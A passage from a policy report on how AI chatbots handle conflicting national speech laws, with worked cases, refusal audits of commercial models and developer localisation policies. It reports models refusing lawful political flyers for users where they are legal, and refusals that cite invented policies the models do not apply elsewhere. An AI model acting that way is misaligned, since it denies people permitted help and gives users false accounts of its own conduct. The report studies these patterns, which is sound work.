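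### Duties that can create a true conflict

A duty changes the result because a model may not be able to fulfil it by refusing. The simplest duty is to inform. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a chatbot to tell people that they are dealing with AI. This creates no conflict, because none of the other five texts forbids that statement. A conflict arises when one state forbids every answer that would fulfil another state's duty.

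The cocktail request could be such a case, since China's standard requires an answer and Saudi law may forbid one. If it does, no single reply satisfies both. The Chinese standard does let a model refuse up to 5 per cent of the sampled questions it should answer. A developer could use that allowance to refuse cocktail requests, but would soon exceed it by refusing every subject that some other country dislikes.

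If a duty to be accurate only forbids false statements, a model can satisfy it by refusing to answer, as it can any other ban, because a refusal makes no claim about the world. The duty creates a real conflict when the model has to say something and one state demands an account that another considers false, or when the law treats silence or omission as misleading. The article of China's Interim Measures that requires providers to uphold the core socialist values also requires them to take effective steps to improve accuracy. The FTC's proposal concerns omission more directly. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes a passage from it that treats undisclosed steering of answers as likely deception.

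Non-discrimination is different because it concerns how a model treats one user compared with another. Suppose a straight boy asks the chatbot how to tell a girl that he likes her, and a gay boy asks how to tell another boy. If the model helps both, it risks breaking Saudi law, and if it helps only the straight boy, it probably breaks Irish law. It could comply with both laws by refusing both boys, so a duty of equal treatment does not by itself make compliance impossible. Compliance becomes impossible if the company is also obliged to answer the straight boy, as China's standard would require. It is also impossible in practice for any company that sells a chatbot for personal advice and will not stop giving it.

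When countries' rules truly conflict, the company has to treat the countries differently, either by varying the answer or by withdrawing from one of them. Both options work only if each state limits its rules to its own territory. Hong Kong's National Security Law of 2020, for example, by its terms covers offences that non-residents commit abroad, so a company that follows it only for users in Hong Kong does not comply with it.

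### The flyer, worked through

Suppose users in Riyadh, Osaka, Berlin and Austin each ask for a flyer criticising King Salman for the imprisonment of people over social media posts.

Two laws apply in Riyadh. The first is the 2017 counter-terrorism law, which bans even indirect portrayals of the king that discredit religion or justice, according to Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia New Counterterrorism Law Enables Abuse* (2017). The Saudi central bank's rulebook lists that law as in force, with amendments from 2020 (SAMA, *Law on Combating the Financing of Terrorism*, 2017). A flyer about unjust imprisonment fits that wording closely. A flyer about the king's transport policy might not, but the second law, the Anti-Cyber Crime Law, has an Article 6 broad enough to cover it. Saudi prosecutors have said they will treat online content that mocks or provokes and disrupts public order as a cybercrime,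 according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The media regulator has since used Article 6 to refer six people for prosecution over posts that it thought incited public opinion, according to Gulf News' *Saudi Arabia refers six people to prosecution over content inciting public opinion*.

Japan, Germany and the United States permit the flyer, but no statute there requires a chatbot to write it. The UAE may object to an attack on a neighbouring king. So far there are only bans, so a model that refuses in all four cities complies with all of them, but people in Osaka, Berlin and Austin would not get a flyer that their own law allows.

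US law may also require companies not to apply foreign restrictions to American users. In an August 2025 letter to technology companies about foreign censorship, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson noted that companies have an incentive to simplify compliance by applying uniform policies across jurisdictions. He said only that applying foreign requirements to American consumers outside the foreign country "might be an unfair practice", and the letter has no legal force of its own. But if a court agreed with him, refusing to write the flyer in Austin because of Saudi law would break US law, even though writing it in Riyadh would still break Saudi law.

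| Answer given to all four users | Saudi law | Japanese and German law | US law on Ferguson's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flyer | Probable breach | Complies | Complies |
| A neutral account of how the Saudi monarchy works | Probably complies | Complies | Possible breach if Saudi law is the reason |
| A refusal that applies Saudi law | Complies | Complies | Possible breach |
| A refusal of flyers about any leader, under a published company policy | Complies | Complies | Probably complies |

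Disclosing that a refusal applies Saudi law may not resolve Ferguson's objections, because he treats deception and unfairness as separate faults. A prominent notice deals with the deception, but someone in Austin is still denied the flyer because of a foreign law. Ridgway, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms*, advise companies to tell US consumers when a foreign government's actions lie behind a policy, but add that the foreign law may itself prohibit this disclosure. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object to disclaimers that the FTC forces on companies, which they regard as compelled speech.

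A company could keep one policy worldwide by refusing flyers about every leader, as the last row of the table shows. If it does this for its own reasons, it is not applying Saudi law to Americans, but people in Austin and Berlin can't get help with flyers about their own presidents. Varying the answer by place restricts fewer people. The model writes the flyer in three cities and refuses in Riyadh, where the user is still denied help with a flyer that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights would protect if Saudi Arabia had joined it. The Oversight Board cites the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights here. Under Principle 23, companies facing conflicting requirements should "seek ways to honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights". The principle is voluntary, and it favours limiting the refusal to the place where the law requires it.

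### Tiananmen Square, worked through

On the night of 3 June 1989 and the next morning, Chinese troops killed hundreds of people in Beijing, possibly several thousand, while clearing pro-democracy protesters from Tiananmen Square and the streets around it. The Chinese government describes the protests as political turmoil that it was right to end.

None of the Chinese AI texts mentions 1989. The standard probably rules out a full account because it would harm the national image, but it doesn't specify what the model should say instead. Developers write their own lists of test questions. One developer could put a question about 1989 on the list of questions the model must refuse, as an obvious invitation to illegal content. Another could put it on the list the model must answer, which includes questions about China's history, and train the model to give the official account.

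Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Japan and the EU have no rule that clearly excludes any of the possible replies. China does, and the United States could if the FTC adopted its proposal and the courts accepted it.

| Answer given to everyone | China, if the model must refuse | China, if the model must answer | The FTC's proposed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full account | Fails | Fails | Complies |
| The official account, with no notice | Fails | Passes | Probable breach |
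| The official account, with a notice that Chinese rules shaped it | Fails | Probably fails | Probably complies |
| A refusal with no reason given | Passes | Fails | Possible breach |
| A refusal that names Chinese rules as the reason | May pass | Fails | Probably complies |

If the question is on the must-refuse list, a refusal that gives its reason may satisfy both countries. The company would have a single policy, but users everywhere would learn nothing about 1989 except that China restricts the subject. This approach would work only if Chinese officials tolerated the explanation and the FTC did not pursue Ferguson's separate point about unfairness.

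If the question is on the must-answer list, no row satisfies both countries' requirements. China then requires an answer that leaves out the killings, and the US reading forbids leaving them out without telling the user. The two requirements conflict only because the developer put the question on this list rather than the other. As with the cocktail request, one failed question would not give the model a failing score overall, so the developer could choose to fail this one.

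Giving different answers in different places would resolve the conflict. The Interim Measures allow this because they apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company can give a full account to a user in Chicago without breaching them. The national standard makes this technically harder. Its pass marks apply to the model's unfiltered output, so a filter for users in China would not be enough. Its test questions must also cover every language the service supports, including English, so a developer cannot just give the official account in Chinese and the full one in English. The developer would need a separate variant for China, or a model trained to adjust its answers to the user's location.

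### Where "by place" becomes unclear

Both solutions assume that a company knows where its user is and which country's rules apply as a result. A Japanese engineer on a week's business trip to Riyadh might ask for the flyer about King Salman. Her account, payment card and language all point to Japan, but her network address points to Saudi Arabia. Saudi criminal law applies to people in the country regardless of nationality, and the Saudi AI principles likewise cover everyone who uses AI within the Kingdom. The legal answer is therefore to refuse, so the product she pays for at home will behave differently during her trip. If she were American, Ferguson's warning about unfairness would not clearly help her, because it concerns consumers outside the foreign jurisdiction.

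If the company goes by the country of the account instead, she gets her flyer in Riyadh but runs a legal risk by having it on her laptop. A Saudi colleague in Osaka would get a refusal that no Japanese law requires. The product would behave more consistently when people travel, but the restrictions of their account's country would still apply abroad. Going by physical location follows the law more closely.

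A virtual private network (VPN) hides a user's location by routing traffic through a computer elsewhere. Someone in Riyadh who connects through Amsterdam appears to be in the Netherlands and gets the flyer. Whether the company has broken Saudi law probably depends on what it knew and what precautions a court would expect. The company could check other clues, such as the phone number, the time zone or the bank that issued the card. But each extra check collects more data about people who may be hiding their location because they fear arrest, and a government could later demand that data. Location checks can also wrongly block a request, as when a Dutch employee whose office network connects through Dubai finds that the chatbot will not draw the cartoon.

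"Place" could mean the location of the user, the servers or the subject of the request. For its study, the Oversight Board sent questions about leaders in ten countries from an address in Australia to computers mainly in the United States. A rule tied to the user would have applied Australian law to every question, and a rule tied to the servers would have applied mainly US law. A rule tied to the subject would have applied Saudi law to questions about the Saudi crown prince. Only a rule tied to the user keeps a country's bans from applying to people who have never been there.

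When a business builds a product on a developer's model, the developer may not know which country the user is in. Suppose a Dubai-based hotel chain builds one concierge chatbot on another company's model for guests in Riyadh, Osaka and Berlin. Every message reaches the developer from the chain's server in Dubai, so when a guest in Osaka asks for a cocktail recipe, the developer sees a request from the UAE and can't tell that the guest is in Japan. If the developer applies the strictest rules of all the countries where the chain operates, the chatbot won't discuss cocktails even with guests in Osaka.

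The hotel chain knows which building the guest is in, so it can choose the answer better than the developer can. It could pass the location to the model in the system prompt, and the contract could make the chain responsible for getting it right. The Oversight Board, however, reads Principle 19 of the UN Guiding Principles as making developers responsible for harms that reach people through their customers' products, and as requiring them to help those customers understand when government pressure has influenced a response. China's Interim Measures treat both the chain and the developer as providers, so both would be answerable for what the concierge at a Shanghai hotel told a guest about 1989.

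## What models are measured to do

A company may be applying Saudi or Chinese restrictions worldwide without having decided to. Researchers test for this by varying the country a request concerns, its language or the model's country of origin, and comparing the answers. Others compare models' answers with surveys of what people in each country believe. Several widely used models refuse more often when a request concerns a government that punishes criticism, even if the request comes from a country where such criticism is legal. Models' answers match the values people report much less closely than their refusals match government restrictions.

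### The Oversight Board's flyers and poems

In March 2026 the Oversight Board put seven requests to ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It asked for two pieces of critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical poem. It also asked for yes-or-no opinions on whether an authority was doing a good job, whether the user should support it and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. Finally, it asked for a justification of violence against the authority and a satirical poem depicting or endorsing violence.

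The Board repeated these requests for ten jurisdictions and four targets in each: a named leader, an office such as "the King", an institution or ruling party, and the government in general. It made each request five times because a model's answers vary, and collected 13,524 responses. All requests were in English and came from an Australian address. The Board used the models through developer access, turned off the hosting companies' extra filters and instructed each model to follow the user's instructions exactly. A program sorted the responses into refusals and answers, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 97 per cent of the time. Evasive replies, such as a "satirical" poem with no criticism in it, counted as refusals.

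Five of the jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) have laws against criticising the authorities and actively enforce them. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The Board used ratings from Freedom House, a US organisation that scores countries on political freedom, as a rough measure of enforcement. Freedom House rates the first five "not free" and the other five "free".

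The models refused 34 per cent of requests for flyers and poems about the restrictive group and 14 per cent of those about the permissive group. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. This estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 2.8 to 27, partly because the study compared only ten jurisdictions.

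The other requests showed no such gap. Models refused 41 per cent of the opinion requests about each group and more than 90 per cent of the requests involving violence.

### Results by model and by leader

The gap came from some of the models and not others. The Oversight Board gives both refusal rates for eight of them.

| Model | Refusals, permissive group | Refusals, restrictive group |
|---|---|---|
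| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The developer's home country does not explain this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4, a US model, had a wider gap than either Chinese model, and two Google models behaved quite differently from each other. GPT-5.2 treated the two groups alike, but it refused nearly a quarter of the requests about each.

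Four of the five restrictive countries had higher refusal rates than every permissive jurisdiction. The fifth ranked below Taiwan, which is one of the permissive jurisdictions. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 per cent of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 47.5 per cent for the other permissive places, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent compared with 7.5 per cent. (Several other rows in the Board's table on Taiwan contradict the Board's text and seem to belong to different models, but the Claude rows match the text.) The models may have learned to treat the whole subject of Taiwan as sensitive because of its dispute with China. Taiwanese speech law cannot explain the refusals, since it allows criticism of the government.

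The next table shows how many times out of five each model refused to write a flyer criticising a named leader.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
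| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 would probably not have helped users in Osaka, Berlin or Austin with a flyer about the Saudi crown prince, although no law in those cities forbids the flyer.

### Rules that seemed not to exist

When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its replies nearly always mentioned penalties under foreign law for insulting a monarch, even though the request came from Australia.

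In other refusals, models cited general policies that they did not follow elsewhere and that, as far as the Oversight Board could tell, did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer about Erdogan, saying its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote the flyers about Trump and King Charles every time. Eight of the ten models sometimes claimed they could not produce material against particular leaders and at other times produced it.

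As the Board points out, a model's account of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of what caused it. The references to Thai law therefore do not prove that Google trained Gemini to obey it. For users, an invented policy is worse than an unexplained refusal because it hides that the answer depends on the country. It also does not protect a company legally, because a policy of refusing flyers about every leader helps only if it exists and the model applies it to everyone.

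When the models did give opinions, they were less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive governments, but also less likely to answer that there were good reasons to protest against them. Concern for the user's safety seems to explain much of the difference on protest. Of 232 answers that advised against protest in the restrictive group, 57 per cent mentioned risk in the accompanying reasoning, compared with 12 per cent of 145 such answers about the permissive group. DeepSeek's models differed on China. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions about Chinese authorities were favourable, as were 84 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's opinions about China, compared with 2 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's opinions about Turkey.

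The Board tested underlying models rather than consumer apps, which add their own system prompts and filters. It did not vary the language or the user's location, so its results don't show what someone in Bangkok would see. It also used a small set of prompts, and the developers have since released newer versions of the models.

### Chinese-built models

The countries in the Board's two groups differ in many ways besides their speech laws. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They wrote three versions of each request, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, and changed only the city names and the word for the government.

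| Models | Refusals, set in China | Refusals, set in a foreign democracy | Refusals, set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese-built | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US-built | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese-built model, provided a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the cities were Chinese and directed the user to official channels. The US-built models also refused more often when the setting was China, though much less often than the Chinese-built models.

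Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request supported the government and whether it involved organising other people. The Chinese-built models refused 54 per cent of requests to organise support for the government, compared with 42 per cent of requests that criticised it without organising anyone. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors were more likely to remove posts that could bring people together than posts that only criticised. In the Oversight Board's own test, most of the models also refused requests for protest flyers more often than requests for poems.

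Language changed the form of the restriction. In English, the Chinese-built models usually refused outright. In Chinese, 23 per cent of their political answers avoided the task without refusing, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. A test that counted only refusals would therefore miss much of the restriction in Chinese.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese-built models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations with each. They asked for information rather than help with activism. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the other five models refused more than 2.8 per cent. Seven of the nine models dated from 2023, so the exact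 rates are mainly of historical interest.

One Chinese-built model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. The national standard's limit on refusing legitimate questions is meant to prevent refusals like DeepSeek's.

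### State media in the training data

A government can also influence a foreign model without regulating its developer, because developers train models on text from the web and governments shape much of that text. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence in six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026.

The first study searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for phrasing from news that the Chinese state scripts or curates. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of the collection. The share was as high as 24 per cent among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or institutions. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports that only about 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.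 A developer who blocked those sites would therefore still collect most of the material.

Companies rarely publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of state media in commercial models. The researchers gave each model the first halves of 2,000 distinctive phrases, 1,000 from state-coordinated media and 1,000 from ordinary web pages. They counted a phrase as memorised if the model's continuation closely matched the real ending (*Memorization Evidence*, on the project's website). Models completed between 3 and 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The state text was therefore probably in their training data, but this does not show that it changed the views they express.

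The third study, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, tested the effect by experiment. The researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, on Chinese news. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in roughly 80 per cent of comparisons on Chinese-language questions about China. Unscripted state-controlled news and general web pages moved the answers in the same direction, but less far. The effect also spread to other languages, especially ones with similar characters, such as Japanese.

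In the fourth and fifth studies, the researchers put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine raters who did not know each answer's original language judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. On questions unrelated to China, their choices were no better than chance, so a Chinese prompt does not make every answer more positive. The same tendency appeared with questions from real users. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that ChatGPT replied in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy.

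The final study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their main language. For each country, the researchers asked about 135 political questions in English and in the main language. Where the press is less free, the main-language answers tended to favour the government more than the English ones did, but there was little difference where the press is free. This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth, political history and how much text their people put online.

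The original audits date from 2023 and 2024 and used models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the main tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The overall patterns held, and the newer models had memorised more of the state phrases.

The two rounds are not fully comparable because, in the repeat of the 37-country study, the researchers left out any question that a model refused in either language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 per cent. Refusing to answer can protect a government, as praise can, so the new scores may understate the difference between those two models.

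### What could be causing the refusals

These studies show that models can carry a country's speech restrictions to users who live outside it, but not that the developers intended this. There are at least four possible causes, and more than one may affect the same model.

Regulation is a plausible reason why Chinese-built models refuse more often, since their developers must keep forbidden content out of their services. Pan and Xu tested two rival explanations. If gaps in Chinese-language training text were the main reason, each model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. Models refused more in Chinese, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese-built and other models. If weaker technology or different customers were the reason, the Chinese-built models should also stand out on harmless questions, but the gap shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive topics.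 ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese-built models, and the version tested dates from before the Interim Measures took effect, but it also came from an academic project, which might explain its openness just as well. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor, but say their study does not prove it.

Chinese regulation cannot directly explain why Claude or Llama refuses to criticise Xi Jinping, since neither Anthropic nor Meta offers its chatbot in mainland China. Training text may contribute to such refusals. If most pages that mention insults to the Thai king also mention prison, a model may learn to connect the two. The experiment with Llama 2 does not establish that training text causes refusals, because it measured how favourable the answers were rather than how often the model refused.

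Another possible explanation is general caution learned in post-training. A developer who rewards a model for avoiding harm to users may unintentionally teach it to treat a flyer as dangerous wherever dissidents go to prison. The frequent mentions of risk and the differences between Google's two models both fit this explanation, and the differences suggest that a developer's choices matter a great deal. The caution could be sensible for a user in Riyadh, though it is misplaced for one in Brisbane.

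Finally, a company may have restricted some subjects on purpose, perhaps after pressure from a government. None of the studies found evidence of this in US-built models, but the models' answers alone could not rule it out.

Comparing models from different countries does not separate these causes. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region affects the choice of training data, supported languages and moderation rules all at once. Developers could learn more by running the same requests before and after post-training, and with and without each filter. The Oversight Board wants companies to look for such effects and disclose them, but outsiders generally cannot run these comparisons on commercial models.

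### How researchers score a match with national values

Refusals are relevant to clauses that forbid content. If a clause instead requires local defaults on moral questions, a developer needs to know whether a model's answers resemble local people's views. Many researchers test this by repeatedly putting the World Values Survey's questions to a model and comparing its answers with the population's. The survey's most recent wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered 93,728 people in 64 countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

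One of the survey's questions is whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, which is close to the care home case. The invented figures below show how a country's people and two models might answer, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Answer | Population | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree (5) | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| Agree (4) | 30% | 100% | 20% |
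| Neither (3) | 10% | 0% | 15% |
| Disagree (2) | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Strongly disagree (1) | 10% | 0% | 15% |
| Average | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Distance from the population's average | | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Overlap with the population's answers | | 30% | 80% |

The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two percentages for each answer. Model A is the better match on the average, but Model B is much better on the overlap because Model A gives the same answer every time and most people in the country would give a different one. A developer could therefore report a good or bad cultural fit for the same model by choosing which score to use.

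A third score is the correlation between a model's estimates and the real averages across several countries. Suppose three countries have averages of 4, 3 and 2, and a model estimates 3.5, 3 and 2.5. The correlation is perfect because the order and relative spacing are right, but the estimated differences between countries are only half as large as the real ones. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared GPT-5's estimates for 150 everyday situations with a survey of many societies, and found that the estimated differences between societies were on average 49 per cent as large as those in the survey.

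### Whether naming the country helps

When a prompt doesn't mention a country, many models give answers closest to the values of Western populations. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries and found that five were closest to the United States, with DeepSeek V3.1 the closest of all. DeepSeek's models were also the furthest from China's measured values, by more than 40 points on the average cultural dimension. A model can evidently follow the Chinese government's restrictions while its ordinary answers are far from what Chinese people say they value. "National values" can mean either a government's official list or the population's own views, and a developer may satisfy only one.

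*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models told to answer as a "typical person" landed among Catholic European countries on a widely used map of world values. When told to answer as someone from a particular country, the models only partly reproduced that country's values. Their answers also varied much less than real people's, as Model A's did.

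A model may match a country's average answers for the wrong reason. Given the word "Egypt", it could draw on what Egyptians believe or on what other people write about Egypt, and the national average may be similar either way. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) proposes a way to tell the difference. If the country's name triggers a single assumption, it should shift the answers in one large step, and details such as a person's age or education should then add little. The study concludes that models mostly work from such assumptions.

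Most of these experiments also differ from how people ordinarily use models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, tests whether prompts that specify one of 13 countries shift four models' answers towards that country's survey answers. An Egyptian who asks about a care home wants advice, and may not want the model to imitate the average Egyptian. A model could score well on the survey and still give advice that ignores what this family has said.

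### What the average does to minorities

In the invented country, the 20 per cent who disagree might all belong to one religious minority. The majority's average answer would then be about 4.4 and the minority's 1.5. Model A, which always answers 4, would be within 0.4 points of the majority but 2.5 points away from the minority. A score based on the national average would not show this difference, because it measures only the model's 0.2-point distance from that average.

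Training a model to score higher on matching a country's values can make it reflect less of the diversity within that country, a trade-off reported in *Aligned but Flattened* (2026). *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) examines agreement within a country, which a national average leaves out. It applies cultural consensus theory, a method for estimating how far members of a group share the same answers, to survey responses from people and models. The survey responses cover ten countries, some much more ethnically mixed than others.

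Overlooking minorities matters legally as well as statistically. A government could present a high score as proof that a model respects national culture, even if the model gives members of a minority advice based on the majority's religion. An assessor applying the Saudi fairness principle, which covers religion, would need separate scores for each group, but national surveys often include too few members of small minorities to provide them.

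### Gulf-built models and religious questions

Independent audits of how Gulf-built models answer political questions are hard to find, but developers have published some tests of their own. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models from the UAE, reports a safety test that includes regional political questions written from two perspectives, governmental and oppositional, to check that the model responds safely and without bias to both. This is a sensible design, but the developers decided what counted as a safe answer, and a polite refusal to criticise a ruler might well pass.

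The same report compares small Arabic-capable models on general safety tests, which cover subjects such as privacy, illegal activities and offensive language. Qatar's Fanar averaged 92.9 out of 100, the smaller Jais 2 model 87.9, the UAE's Falcon-H1 86.4 and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM 80.8. A ministry can't use these scores to judge whether a model respects "cultural values" in any sense beyond ordinary safety.

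Religious knowledge is easier to test, because scholars have written down the rulings. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested models on Islamic rulings in Arabic and English, and sorted the correct answers by the four main Sunni schools of law. The schools disagree on some rulings, so a model that gives a single "Islamic" answer will mislead some Muslims. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most accurate. Fanar and Google's Gemini were better at recognising when not to answer. These refusals are useful in a different way from political ones, because they keep believers from getting a confident wrong answer. All the models did worse in Arabic than in English.

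## How developers have handled conflicting national demands

Companies have responded to conflicting national demands in seven main ways. They have stayed out of a market, blocked content in one country, told users when content was left out, tuned a separate national version, handed the local service to a domestic partner, released model weights for others to adapt, or refused a request everywhere. Many companies combine several of these. The demands usually rest on binding law. Companies' own policies are voluntary, but a company that breaks a published promise may be deceiving its customers under US consumer law.

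### Staying out of a market

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so they do not have to train a model to give the official account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers' access to its models in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than half owned by owners from countries it does not serve, including China, wherever the companies are based. Anthropic cited legal and security risks, so the decision is weak evidence of how it would respond to a demand about values alone.

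A model can still be available in a country that its developer does not serve. When OpenAI cut off Chinese developers, Microsoft kept offering OpenAI's models to eligible business customers in China from data centres outside the mainland.

A company can also withdraw while it negotiates. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. The service returned four weeks later with new privacy notices and age checks. Because the dispute was about data, OpenAI could settle it without changing what ChatGPT said about any subject.

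A developer that stays out of a country protects its users elsewhere from that country's rules, but people inside the country lose far more than the forbidden answers. A student in Shanghai can't use ChatGPT for help with chemistry homework, even though no Chinese rule forbids such help, and will probably use a domestic chatbot that follows all the rules.

### Blocking content in one country

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people privately and also posts publicly on the social network X. Three governments acted against it within seven months.

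| Country | Cause | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Posts insulting President Erdogan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values | Criminal investigation and a court order against about 50 posts, July 2025 | Turkey blocked the posts, but Grok stayed available |
| Indonesia | Sexual images of real people, including children, made without consent | Block on the whole chatbot, 10 January 2026 | Conditional return on 1 February, under supervision |
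| Malaysia | The same kind of images | Block on the whole chatbot, 11 January 2026 | Return on 23 January, after X added safeguards |

The Turkish order was narrow because a court can list the addresses of public posts. Insults that Grok writes in private conversations have no such addresses, so to stop them Turkey would have to block the chatbot or make xAI change the model or its filters.

Indonesia's communications minister called the sexual images a serious violation of human rights and dignity, without needing to appeal to national culture. Such a ban protects the people in the pictures, one of the aims the ICCPR lists. Turkey is also a party to the ICCPR, but its case is much weaker because the UN Human Rights Committee does not consider insulting a public figure enough to justify a penalty.

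xAI's response combined a worldwide rule with a local one. In mid-January it stopped Grok's account on X from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, wherever the user was. It also blocked people from generating new images of this kind in countries where they are illegal. Someone with a VPN may get around the second measure.

### OpenAI's promise to tell users what is missing

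Under OpenAI's localisation policy of 6 February 2026, a government can obtain a system that speaks with a local accent, obeys local law and reflects local norms and values. In consumer products such as ChatGPT, however, OpenAI says that localisation "cannot change the substance or balance of facts".

The policy also covers content that a law requires OpenAI to leave out. In each affected response, OpenAI will tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information, and will identify anything it has added. For example, someone in Riyadh who asks for a history of the Saudi monarchy might get an answer with a note that it omits criticism of the king because of Saudi law.

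These promises are hard to reconcile. A history with every criticism removed has a different balance of facts, even if it includes a note about the omissions. The most sensible reading is that OpenAI will omit some facts when a law requires it but will not change the facts to suit a culture.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, says in its 27 October 2025 version that localisation should never override any principle above the "guideline" level, "except as it relates to legal compliance" (OpenAI, 2025). Guidelines are the weakest defaults, such as rules about style, and context alone can change them. The principle of objectivity ranks higher, so a government can't override it by asking for a friendlier account of its history, though it might be able to by passing a law.

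Under OpenAI's exception for legal compliance, Article 6 of the Saudi Anti-Cyber Crime Law could justify a departure from objectivity, but SDAIA's Humanity principle could not, because it is not binding. OpenAI does not define "legal compliance". A condition in an operating licence probably counts, while an informal call from a ministry probably does not. OpenAI also does not limit the exception to laws that meet the ICCPR test, so a ban on criticising a king could qualify as easily as a ban on child abuse material.

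| | Localisation policy, February 2026 | Model Spec, red-line principles |
|---|---|---|
| What localisation may change | Language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts | Guideline-level defaults, and more if legal compliance requires it |
| Notice when local law changes an answer | In each response, with the type of information and the reason | "Further transparency" about significant changes, in no fixed form |
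| Information added for a country | OpenAI will identify it | No separate rule |
| Products covered by these promises | OpenAI's own consumer products | OpenAI's own consumer products; OpenAI encourages other developers and organisations to follow them |

OpenAI reorganised the latest Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, around five values, including honesty and transparency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the new text with the earlier one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the red-line principles are unchanged, so the exception for legal compliance remains.

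Two other changes in the new version are relevant to national demands. The first is a default to follow relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This is close to a company's version of a cultural-values clause. It resembles the advice in MOCAI's ethics guide to follow the norms of the community a system serves, and it raises the same problem of identifying that community. For an Emirati asking about a care home, the relevant norms could be those of the country, the family or the medical profession. Users can tell the model to ignore this default.

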